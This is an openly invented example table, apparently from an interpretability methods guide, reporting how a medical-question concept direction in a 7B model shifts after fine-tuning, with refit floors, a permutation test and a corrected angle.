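The following example is invented. It describes a comparison of one concept direction before and after fine-tuning.

| Item | Entry |
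|---|---|
| Claim | Change: fine-tuning rotated the direction for medical questions |
| Checkpoints | A 7B model and one fine-tuned version, trained directly from it |
| Artifact | Difference in means at the last prompt token |
| Layer | 16, chosen before the analysis |
| Data | 400 medical and 400 other questions per fit, with the same formatting at both checkpoints |
| Repeats | Five fits per checkpoint, each on a separate sample |
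| Null | Refits at the same checkpoint |
| Measured similarity | Average cosine of 0.84 between checkpoints |
| Floor | Refit similarities of 0.94 and 0.92, so 0.93 expected with no change |
| Excess change | 0.09, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Test | p = 0.008 from shuffling the checkpoint labels |
| Corrected angle | 25 degrees, compared with 33 before correction |
| Not tested | Other fine-tuning runs, other layers and other kinds of text |

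For a claim of sameness, the test row should instead give the largest change consistent with the data. If the excess had been 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015, the bound from the previous section would be about 0.035. Publishing the ten fitted directions would also let readers check the floor or calculate a different one.
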